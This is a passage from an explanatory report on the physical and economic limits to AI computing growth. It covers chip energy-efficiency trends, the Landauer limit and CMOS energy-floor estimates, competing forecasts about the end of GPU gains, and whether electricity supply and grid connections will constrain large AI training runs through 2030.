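| 45°C (Rubin as sold) | 0.82 V | 0.213 J |
| 60°C | 0.85 V | 0.274 J |

A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. The two cooler rows assume a better heat spreader as well as a cooler radiator, and nobody has tested any row except Rubin's own. The estimates suggest that cooling could save around a fifth. Voltage has changed little, as Taur expected in 2002 that it would stall at about 1 volt, and Rubin's 0.82 volts is close to that.

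### Forecasts that the gains will end

In 2019 Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University described a possible "accelerator wall". They used the datasheets of thousands of chips to separate accelerators' gains from better transistors from their gains from specialised design. They argued that once transistor budgets stop growing, designers will run out of new ways to arrange a fixed number of transistors for a given task, and the returns from specialising will shrink too.

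Dally attributes only a factor of 2.5 to the process, which looks like a counterexample to the argument of Fuchs and Wentzlaff. Much of the other factor of 400 became available because the task changed, as AI researchers found that their models worked with 16 bits, then 8, and trained them accordingly. The argument is stronger for fixed tasks, such as decoding a particular video format, where the designer cannot change what the chip has to compute.

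In 2022, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, forecast when GPUs would stop getting faster. Its *Predicting GPU Performance* fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that transistor size and number of cores explain almost all of the growth in speed. The forecast assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a single silicon atom, and that a core needs a certain minimum number of transistors. In the median projection, transistors stop shrinking around 2030, designers keep simplifying cores until about 2033, and speed then stops increasing. The projected plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

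It is too early to check those dates. The H100 does about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a little below the lower end of Epoch AI's forecast plateau. But the forecast matters less for AI than it seems to, because it leaves out special matrix circuits (Nvidia calls them tensor cores), shorter number formats and chips stacked in three dimensions. With matrix circuits and 16-bit numbers, the H100 already reaches 10^15 FLOP/s, the top of the forecast range.

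Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI known for his work on short number formats, gave a much earlier end date. In the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) wrote that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". He argued that performance per unit of cost peaked around 2018, and that chip makers then added a series of one-time features, including 16-bit arithmetic, matrix circuits, high-bandwidth memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit formats. From his research on how accuracy falls as numbers get shorter, he concluded that going beyond the present formats would trade memory against speed without a clear gain. He expected better arrangements of many chips in one rack to keep helping, but only until 2026 or 2027.

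He reasoned that each equal gain in an AI model's quality requires multiplying the computation. Developers' costs rose only moderately while chips also improved by multiples, but without those improvements costs rise by the full multiple. He therefore expected scaling to last one or two more years.

Dettmers and Dally both attribute the past decade's gains to a list of features, most of which chip makers cannot add again, but they disagree about whether the list will grow. Most of the list was also used up in 2018, before 4-bit formats and sparsity, so the same fact today is weak evidence that the list will not grow. Dettmers's stronger argument is that some features have hard limits, since a number format needs at least one bit and an instruction's overhead cannot fall below zero.

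Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his essay, leading training runs use only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity, and the share is often below 10 per cent when models answer users. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips came into use. According to notes on a debate between the two men in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu thinks AI agents can already write GPU kernels, the skilled work needed to use chips more fully.

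Raising utilization from 20 per cent to 100 would give a factor of 5, as much as about five years of growth at 40 per cent. No real program reaches 100 per cent, so the actual gain would be smaller, and developers can make it only once. Chips also spend much of their idle time waiting for data, the constraint Dettmers stresses. Fu's reply is therefore good evidence against an end to growth within one or two years, but weaker evidence about the 2030s.

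### The record to late 2026

AI chips are still becoming more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the energy efficiency of leading chips has doubled about every two years. It lists the H100 at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic and Meta's MTIA chip at 2.1 × 10^12. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* put the improvement at roughly 40 per cent a year and noted that demand for computation was growing faster.

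The exact rate depends on which chips the trend includes. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* earlier estimated that the efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubles every 3.0 years, or grows 26 per cent a year. A trend based only on record-holding chips is steeper than one based on every product on sale, as is also the case for single-core benchmark scores.

Chip prices seem inconsistent with Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018. In Epoch AI's comparison of chips sold at the end of 2025, the GB300, a Blackwell product, delivers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 generation. Dettmers could answer that the gain comes from one-off features, but buyers still get more computation for their money.

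Raw operations per second have also begun to understate progress. In a November 2026 entry, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure accounts for memory and the links between chips. Dettmers had expected such gains to fade in 2026 or 2027, but they had not faded by November 2026.

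### Landauer's limit

All these gains reduce waste, and physics sets a minimum for what remains. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Before the erasure, the bit could have been 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The number of possible states has halved, and the second law of thermodynamics allows that only if the disorder somewhere else rises by as much, which means heat flowing out.

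Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't show which of the other three input pairs produced it.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) forecast that processors would reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, within 15 to 60 years. It assumed that computations per unit of energy would keep doubling every 1.57 years, as they had from 1946 to 2009, but after 2000 the doubling time had already lengthened to about 2.7 years. Present chips are also far from the limit. The H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, enough to erase 240 million bits at that limit, while a multiplication erases at most a few thousand.

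### An estimate for real transistors

A practical chip cannot get close to Landauer's limit, because it has to be reliable and has to send signals along wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, tried to work out how efficient conventional chips could become. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

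E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the heat from one transistor switch, N the number of switches in an operation, C the wire capacitance per metre, L the length of wire that goes with each switch, and V the supply voltage.

A transistor whose energy barrier was as low as Landauer's minimum would flip at random from heat alone, so Ho and colleagues set Q at 10 to 350 times that minimum. They based N on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. Roughly a tenth of the transistors in a chip switch in any clock step, so their lowest value for N is 30. Their highest, 3,000, allows for control circuits and other overhead. They also allowed for a tenfold reduction in the capacitance of wires, which has stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre for 15 years.

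| Quantity | Range | Middle of the range (geometric) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch, Q | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance, C | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F/m | 6.3 × 10^-11 F/m |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

With the middle values, switching takes 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and the wires take 5.5 × 10^-17, which together allow about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10^15. Their result is lower than the one from the middle values because the total energy is large whenever either switching or the wires use a lot.

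Ho and colleagues left out leakage, which would have seemed unreasonable twenty years earlier. At 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor, a typical figure for older designs, the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts. But in the 2010s chip makers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate surrounds a raised channel on three sides and so controls it much better. By the figures Ho and colleagues use, the same 80 billion transistors would leak about a hundredth of a watt. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that leakage accounts for 8 per cent of Rubin's energy per token, which is still small but much more than those figures imply.

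The figure of 4.7 × 10^15 is for 4-bit operations. Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. They consider this a median estimate, with even odds that progress ends below or above it. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, and in their summary they put the remaining improvement at 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

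If energy efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, chips will use up a 207-fold margin in about 16 years, which is 2038 counting from the H100's launch in 2022.

### What the floor would allow

Ho and colleagues also calculated how large a training run could be at the energy floor. A run that used as much energy as the world did in 2021, about 5 × 10^20 joules, could perform about 10^35 FLOP, or roughly 10 billion times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Even if training computation grew fivefold every year, reaching that size would take about 14 years from GPT-4.

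No one will use a year of the world's energy on one model, so the figure is an upper bound. A more ordinary training run would use 1 gigawatt of chip power for 100 days, or 8.6 × 10^15 joules. That is enough for 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP on H100s running at their peak, or 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP on chips at the estimated floor. Once chips reached the floor, larger runs would need proportionally more electricity.

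Electricity has also been a small part of the cost of computation so far. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips get much cheaper while electricity does not, the energy floor will also become a floor on the price of computation.

### How firm the estimate is

The 207-fold margin rests on assumptions that pull in different directions.

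| Assumption | Room above the H100 | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 207-fold | 16 |
| Low end of the published range | 50-fold | 12 |
| High end of the published range | 1,000-fold | 21 |
| Supply voltage stays at 0.7 V | about 45-fold | 11 |
| Energy grows in line with the number of bits | about 840-fold | 20 |

The middle value for supply voltage is 0.24 volts, less than a third of what Rubin uses. Theorists have calculated that a transistor could switch at 0.036 volts, but other work cited by Ho and colleagues finds that leakage makes anything below about 0.2 volts wasteful, and that practical circuits need about 0.5. If the supply stayed at 0.7 volts and the other middle values held, an operation would take nearly five times as much energy. The industry has tried to lower the voltage since the early 2000s with little success, so this is the most doubtful of the estimate's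 optimistic assumptions.

The square rule fits the multiplier better than it fits a whole chip. The H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, not the four times the rule would give, because the load on wires and memory grows only in proportion to the number of bits. If the floor at 16 bits were only four times the floor at 4 bits, the margin would be about 840-fold. Moving training from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers would also bring a gain on top of any improvement in the circuits. Fu counts 4-bit training among the gains still to come, while Dettmers thinks that formats shorter than 4 bits will bring no clear benefit.

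Ho and colleagues state that they count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, which makes their estimate an upper bound on efficiency. Fetching one bit from a memory chip takes about 5 picojoules today, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80. An operation at the floor would take 0.0034 picojoules. Unless memory improved too, a chip would have to use each number it fetched more than 20,000 times before the arithmetic used as much energy as the fetching, compared with about 110 times on the H100. Energy for moving data is therefore likely to slow efficiency gains well before chips reach the floor for arithmetic, unless designers bring memory much closer to the processor.

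**Reversible computing.** The estimate assumes that a chip turns the energy stored in its transistors and wires into heat at every switch. A circuit can in principle recover most of that energy if it charges and discharges slowly, a method called adiabatic switching. If the circuit's outputs also always determine its inputs, it would erase no bits and so avoid Landauer's limit too. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* calls reversible computing the only way around that limit.

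The method is slower, because the energy saving depends on switching slowly. Circuits also have to keep intermediate results that they would normally overwrite. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to rebuild their chips around the timing of such signals. They left the method out for that reason, along with analogue circuits, computing inside memory and chips that calculate with light. They expect training runs beyond 10^35 FLOP to need a change of that kind.

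## Electricity supply as a limit on AI training

AI chips do about 40 per cent more work per joule each year, but developers have been using about four times as much computation in their largest training runs each year, so each new record run tends to need more electricity than the last. Many analysts expect a shortage of electricity to slow or stop the growth in computation. A similar forecast in 1999, about personal computers and the internet, was badly wrong. The evidence for a shortage is much better this time, because data centres can wait years for a grid connection and grid operators are running short of spare capacity. But by late 2026 developers had found enough power to stay ahead of the growth in training that Epoch AI projected in 2024, partly by installing their own generators.

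### Half the grid within a decade

In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", in which Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the dispute that followed between Mills and Lovins, a physicist known for his work on energy efficiency.

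*The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, quotes the calculation behind Huber and Mills's forecast. They counted at least 100 million devices on the internet, each using hundreds to thousands of kilowatt-hours a year, and arrived at a total of 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours), about 8 per cent of US demand. Adding the electricity used to build and run chips and computers outside the network raised the share to 13 per cent. From this, they thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the digital economy within ten years.

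Their total works out to 2,900 kilowatt-hours a year per device, or 330 watts continuously. An office PC and its monitor drew well under half of that, and only while switched on, so most of the total had to come from the equipment the PCs connected to. More than half of the total came from three categories, one of which was the mainframe computers serving major commercial websites. Mills also attributed part of the electricity used by office PCs to the internet, though companies had many other reasons to buy PCs.

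RMI, the energy research organisation that Lovins co-founded, reports that scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later found that the claim was about eight times too high. It also notes that Huber and Mills prepared their paper for the Greening Earth Society, which was funded by the coal-focused Western Fuels Association.

The forecast's growth rate was less extreme than its starting point. The share would nearly quadruple in a decade, from 13 per cent to 50. If the 13 per cent was also eight times too high, the same growth would have taken the true share to about 6 per cent, and the forecast would have been much less memorable.

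People kept citing the figures after they were corrected. A researcher at Berkeley Lab complained that they had become conventional wisdom and that even people "who ought to know better" still used them. Huber and Mills did not retract their claim. In an article four years later, republished by the Manhattan Institute, they wrote that later research had borne out their conclusions. They restated these conclusions, putting the share at well over 10 per cent and predicting that digital demand would push up electricity use for a long period.

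### Flat, then rising

NASEO, the association of US state energy officials, compares the forecast with the outcome. Data centres, the buildings that house servers, used about 2 per cent of US electricity in 2010. That figure excludes home and office computers, but adding any plausible estimate for them would still leave the total far below half.

Data centres' consumption then stayed nearly flat for most of a decade. Server owners ran more programs on each machine and moved work from small server rooms into large facilities with efficient cooling, so they could do far more computing with little extra electricity. Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts consumption at 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the US total. The same group's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard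 and colleagues, 2026), revises the estimates for earlier years slightly downwards and extends the forecast to 2030.

| Year | US data centres | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | | about 2% |
| 2014 | 58 TWh | |
| 2017 | 60 to 80 TWh | |
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 192 TWh | 4.7% |
| 2030 (forecast) | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) | 11.8% (9.5 to 15.3%) |

Most of the expected increase comes from AI. Smith and colleagues estimate that the United States had 30.9 million servers in 2024, of which 4.2 million contained accelerators. They expect nearly 19 million AI servers by 2030, almost 40 per cent of the total.

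Their method, like that of Huber and Mills, multiplies the number of machines by the electricity each one uses. But Smith and colleagues take the number of machines from industry shipment data, and separately estimate how much power each type of server draws when idle and when busy. Their starting estimate also agrees with those of several industry analysts, who put consumption in 2023 at 150 to 200 TWh. An eightfold error in that estimate is therefore very unlikely, though their 2030 forecast could still be far off.

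### A training run of 6 gigawatts

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the computation used in training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's training.

Epoch AI based its estimate of the power such a run would need on Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days and took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the networking, ordinary processors, cooling and power distribution brings the total to 1,700 watts. The run therefore needed 27 megawatts.

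| Step | Effect on power | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27 MW | 16,000 chips at 1,700 W |
| More computation | × 5,000 | Fourfold growth a year to 2030 |
| More efficient chips | ÷ 4 | Gains of 28% a year since 2010 |
| 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit | ÷ 2 | H100s do twice as many 8-bit operations a second |
| Longer runs | ÷ 3 | Runs have been getting 20% longer each year |
| Run in 2030 | 5.6 GW | Epoch AI rounds this to 6 |

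Together, the three reductions cut the power needed by a factor of 24. It would be 17 gigawatts if runs in 2030 still took 72 days, or 11 gigawatts if training stayed at 16 bits. Six years of efficiency gains of 40 per cent a year would instead bring it down to about 3 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought runs would probably not last more than a year, because developers would want to start again with better chips and methods.

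A 5.6-gigawatt run lasting 216 days would use 29 TWh, or about 0.7 per cent of the electricity that the United States uses in a year. American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023 and had a total capacity of about 1,200, so the country could easily supply one such run. The difficulty is delivering all the power to one place or a few places, as a developer would want. The largest factories, such as aluminium smelters, need only about 1 gigawatt.

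### Where 6 gigawatts could come from

Epoch AI expected developers to be able to supply a single training site with 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania, although two utilities were trying to limit it to 300 megawatts. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility company, said that 1-gigawatt locations existed but that a 5-gigawatt one would be hard to find. In Northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centres in the country, nearly 300 data centres shared about 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected the region to reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030 and thought a single site was unlikely to exceed that.

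A developer can also split a run between sites in several regions, if the links between them are fast enough. To estimate how much power one company could gather this way, Epoch AI worked through the following steps:

- US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which could grow 15 per cent a year to 90 by 2030.
- Work other than AI would need about 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI.
- The company with the largest share might hold a third of the 30.
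- It could give up to 80 per cent of its share to one training run, which comes to about 8 gigawatts.

After accounting for uncertainty in each step, Epoch AI put the range at 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for training runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit AI training first, followed by the capacity to make chips. But its central estimate of the available power was 8 gigawatts, more than the 6 gigawatts that the trend required, so it also concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. It deliberately assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts already forecast. Developers willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could get considerably more.

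### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI now tracks large data centres with satellite images and permits, so two years of the forecast can be checked. It identifies the largest site at each date, measured in H100 equivalents. In September 2024, Colossus 1, the first data centre of xAI (now part of SpaceX), overtook a Google site as the largest.

| Date | Largest AI site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
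| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026, as projected in June | Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,100,000 |

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still ranked Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest in the world. The record for computing capacity has doubled every 7 months since 2024, and Epoch AI found that the record for power has doubled every 10 months. At these rates, computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold. Computing capacity per unit of power therefore grows 1.4-fold a year, which matches the 40 per cent yearly gain in chip efficiency.

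These sites can support larger training runs than the 2024 trend implied. Training Llama 3.1 405B used about 40 per cent of its chips' peak 16-bit performance. At the same utilization, 1.1 million H100 equivalents would perform 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If the largest run grew fourfold each year from Llama, it would reach only about 10^27 FLOP by late 2026.

The largest run on public record is smaller than that. *Power & grid demand*, a tracking page that uses Epoch AI's data, lists xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 was about three times above the trend at its release, but the page lists nothing larger since. Developers no longer publish these figures for most leading models, so larger runs may well exist. The page also lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at about a sixth of the computation of its earlier GPT-4.5, so OpenAI evidently chose a smaller run even though it had enough power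 for a larger one.

Final training runs also use only a small part of a developer's computing capacity. According to the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), they account for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments and unreleased models. A developer short of electricity could therefore still enlarge its biggest run for a while by cutting back on experiments.

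Total capacity has also grown faster than forecast. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that AI would have 30 gigawatts in the United States in 2030. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a later projection of 50 gigawatts for 2030, and Ostrovsky projects 100 if the trend holds.

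### The case that the grid is the bottleneck

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Its central measure is speed to power, or how soon a planned data centre can get electricity. In Northern Virginia the wait can be up to seven years.

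Such delays arise because some parts of an electricity system take much longer to build than others. The first three figures below and the figure for power plants come from Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, and the last comes from Epoch AI (2025).

| What has to be ready | Typical time |
|---|---|
| New transmission line | about 10 years |
| Connection of a new power plant to the grid | 5 years on average |
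| Transformer | up to 2 years |
| Gas or solar plant | under 2 years |
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | can be 2 years or less |

A company can build a data centre and a power plant to supply it long before the grid can connect them.

Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity but cannot get it to where the data centres are. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, as much as 313,000 median family homes use.

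Grid operators also need a reserve margin, which is spare capacity above the highest demand they expect. Works in Progress, which published Gillett's essay, lists three operators that are running short. ERCOT, which supplies 90 per cent of Texas's electricity, forecasts that it will not have enough capacity to meet demand in summer 2028. PJM, whose grid is the largest in America and runs from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to cover its projected demand. MISO, which operates between Louisiana and Minnesota, warned that its risks could grow unless companies add new plants.

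Building gas plants is the obvious way to increase electricity supply, but turbine manufacturers have long backlogs. Mother Jones (2025) reported that GE Vernova, the leading American maker of gas turbines, had orders for roughly the next decade.

Developers have responded by generating power on site to reduce or eliminate their need for grid power. SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that follows chips and data centres, reports that Microsoft signed for more than 5 gigawatts of such capacity in roughly the first nine months of 2026, including 2.7 gigawatts with Chevron. Google, which had been the most reluctant of the large companies to burn gas on site, is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at a campus in Armstrong County and 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming. According to SemiAnalysis, many leading developers plan on-site plants of 5 gigawatts or more in Texas, where gas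 permits are easier to get.

These deals are good evidence that the grid is a serious obstacle, since few companies would run their own power stations if they could connect to it. They are also the best evidence that it does not stop construction.

### Paying to get round the queue

In December 2025 Epoch AI argued, in a newsletter on America's AI power problem, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. According to Ostrovsky's July 2026 guide, the main reason is that energy costs little compared with the chips it runs, so a developer that can afford the chips can usually afford the power.

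By Epoch AI's 2024 figures, chips cost far more than the power plants needed to run them. An H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts, so a developer spent about $17,600 on chips for each kilowatt. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 if it captures 95 per cent of its carbon dioxide. Building and running the more expensive plant would add about 20 per cent to the price of the chip. Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40 per cent by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper per operation faster than they are getting more energy-efficient.

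Developers have good reason to accept expensive electricity if it arrives sooner, because their chips lose value while they wait. Epoch AI estimated that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, so the same computing power costs about 30 per cent less after a year. An H100 left idle for a year loses roughly $9,000 of its value, while the plant and fuel to run it cost about $6,000, even with carbon capture.

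xAI, for example, brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in only 122 days by installing gas turbines. Solar plants take less than two years to build, but they produce nothing at night, and today's batteries run down after a few hours.

Data centres could also draw less power when other demand peaks. Grids are built for the highest demand of the year, so they have plenty to spare most of the time. A Duke University study described by Mother Jones found that if new users cut their annual consumption by 0.5 per cent, the existing grid could serve nearly 100 gigawatts of additional demand. Ostrovsky gives 76 gigawatts for a cut of 0.25 per cent. A 0.5 per cent cut equals 44 hours of complete shutdown a year, so a data centre would lose very little computing. But a large training run needs steady power, and Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already reduce their use at peak times if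 it were easy. Doing so would not shorten the wait for a transmission line either, because the power still has to reach the site.

The fuel supply looks manageable. The National Center for Energy Analytics estimates that the extra plants would raise demand for American gas by 10 to 20 per cent, while new export terminals will add about as much. It considers the country technically capable of meeting this demand and attributes most of the difficulty to institutions and regulation. The United States added a net 250 gigawatts of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 a year. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres will need 17.4 gigawatts of new grid connections a year until 2030, and some of that demand will bypass the grid.

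The limited supply of turbines weakens the argument from cost. A company that pays more for an earlier delivery pushes back another buyer's delivery, and total supply grows only as fast as manufacturing capacity. Fuel cells and smaller turbines adapted from aircraft engines help because other factories make them. SemiAnalysis has raised the possibility that gas turbine orders will peak for a time, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage that keeps getting worse.

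### Whether the demand is real

Other critics doubt the shortage because they doubt the demand forecasts. American grid planners nearly doubled their five-year forecast of growth in electricity demand, from 2.6 per cent to 4.7. The Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the head of the power producers' own association warned of "irrational exuberance". It also cites an Ohio River Valley Institute report that data centres will probably add only a third of the demand PJM expects. Developers announce more than they build, and SemiAnalysis describes separating a few real campuses of 5 gigawatts or more from others that show no sign of credible development.

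Measured electricity use gives these critics some support. Consumption in 2024 was at the low end of the range Berkeley Lab had estimated, mainly because fewer GPUs had shipped than earlier data suggested. Market analysts have also cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half. But they have raised their revenue forecasts, because manufacturers are selling fewer but larger chips that each use more power.

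Forecasts of how much electricity American data centres will use in 2030 have risen overall. In 2024 Epoch AI cited a Goldman Sachs projection of 400 TWh. The International Energy Agency projected about 430 TWh in early 2025, and Smith and colleagues now expect 649 TWh. They also report that EPRI, the power industry's research institute, gives a range of 390 to 800 TWh. Even the lowest of these figures would be double the consumption of 2024.

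A lower forecast of electricity demand mostly weakens the case that electricity supply will limit AI training. If data centres end up needing a third of the electricity PJM expects, developers will have less trouble powering their largest training runs.

### Neighbours and permits

Neighbours can block a data centre even when the developer can easily pay for it. In Memphis, xAI powered Colossus 1 with gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. Ostrovsky describes this as a local problem, since many data centres are far from towns or use the ordinary grid.

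The effect on electricity bills is less clear. Prices in states with many data centres, such as Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. In early 2026, however, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame the demand forecasts of PJM, the region's grid operator. Prices rose much less in Texas, which relies less on forecasts to set them.

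Some places have temporarily stopped approving data centres. Lawsuits now claim that such moratoria are unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline listed in the newsletter Faster, Please! A ban in one county mainly sends a developer to another, so opposition would have to spread across many states before it limited total construction. Local opposition can still delay a particular project by years, and it tends to push construction towards places such as Texas that already expect electricity shortages.

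### Longer build times

In 2025, Epoch AI made a different argument for a slowdown, in which electricity is one of several causes. It argued that investors will not commit a trillion dollars at once to an uncertain technology. They will fund one step, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Larger steps mean longer waits, because larger projects require things that take longer to build.

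| What a developer has to do | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

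Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year of delay. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion of computing equipment and was multiplying it by about 2.2 a year, a rate that would take it to a trillion dollars around 2030. Because of the lengthening delays, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level in 2035 instead. The argument applies to a developer's whole stock of chips, so a single training run could keep growing for another year or two if the developer gave it a larger share.

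Little of this had happened by late 2026. In November Epoch AI found that spending on computing was quadrupling each year at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and tripling at OpenAI. Some projects also moved faster than Epoch AI had expected. In 2025 it cited a completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 gigawatts. Its later data put Hyperion at the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

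Current plans suggest that growth in the capacity of the largest AI site may slow. After Colossus 2 in July 2026, none of the sites that Epoch AI tracked was due to set a new record until October 2027. Growth from 1.1 million H100 equivalents to Hyperion's 3.7 million in 18 months would be a doubling every 10 months, compared with every 7 months since 2024. Epoch AI's data cover only about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, so an untracked site could still set a record before October 2027. Even a doubling every 10 months would multiply the capacity of the largest site by 2.3 each year.

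### A rate limit, and how it differs from 2005

Several publications warn that electricity supply could limit AI. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* forecasts that the AI boom will halt by 2030. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* compares the present power shortage with the end of Dennard scaling, which it describes as the end of "automatic" progress, and its subtitle warns that power could put a ceiling on American innovation.

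The end of Dennard scaling is one reason AI needs so much electricity. Had it continued, today's chips would do the same work on a small fraction of the power.

The end of Dennard scaling is a misleading guide to how limits on electricity supply will affect AI training. Chip designers in 2005 had run into a physical limit, because at room temperature it takes 60 millivolts of gate voltage to cut a transistor's leakage tenfold, and spending more money does not lower that figure. No similar constant limits how many power stations a country can build.

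Extra power also adds more computing capacity in a data centre than in a single processor core. Making a core faster requires raising its voltage along with its frequency, so power grows with roughly the cube of the speed, and doubling the power makes the core about 26 per cent faster. A developer who doubles the power of a data centre can run twice as many chips. Training splits well across many chips, so most of that extra capacity is useful as long as the links between them keep up. AI developers therefore have a strong reason to pay for more power, while processor buyers in 2005 had little.

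Electricity therefore limits how fast AI's power use can grow, and that limit can still matter. Horton points out that if AI's power use went on growing tenfold every five years, American data centres would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, more electricity than all American users buy today. Growing from 50 to 500 gigawatts in five years would take 90 gigawatts of new capacity a year, more than three times the pace of the gas boom of the 2000s. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that going much beyond 100 gigawatts would require an unprecedented effort.

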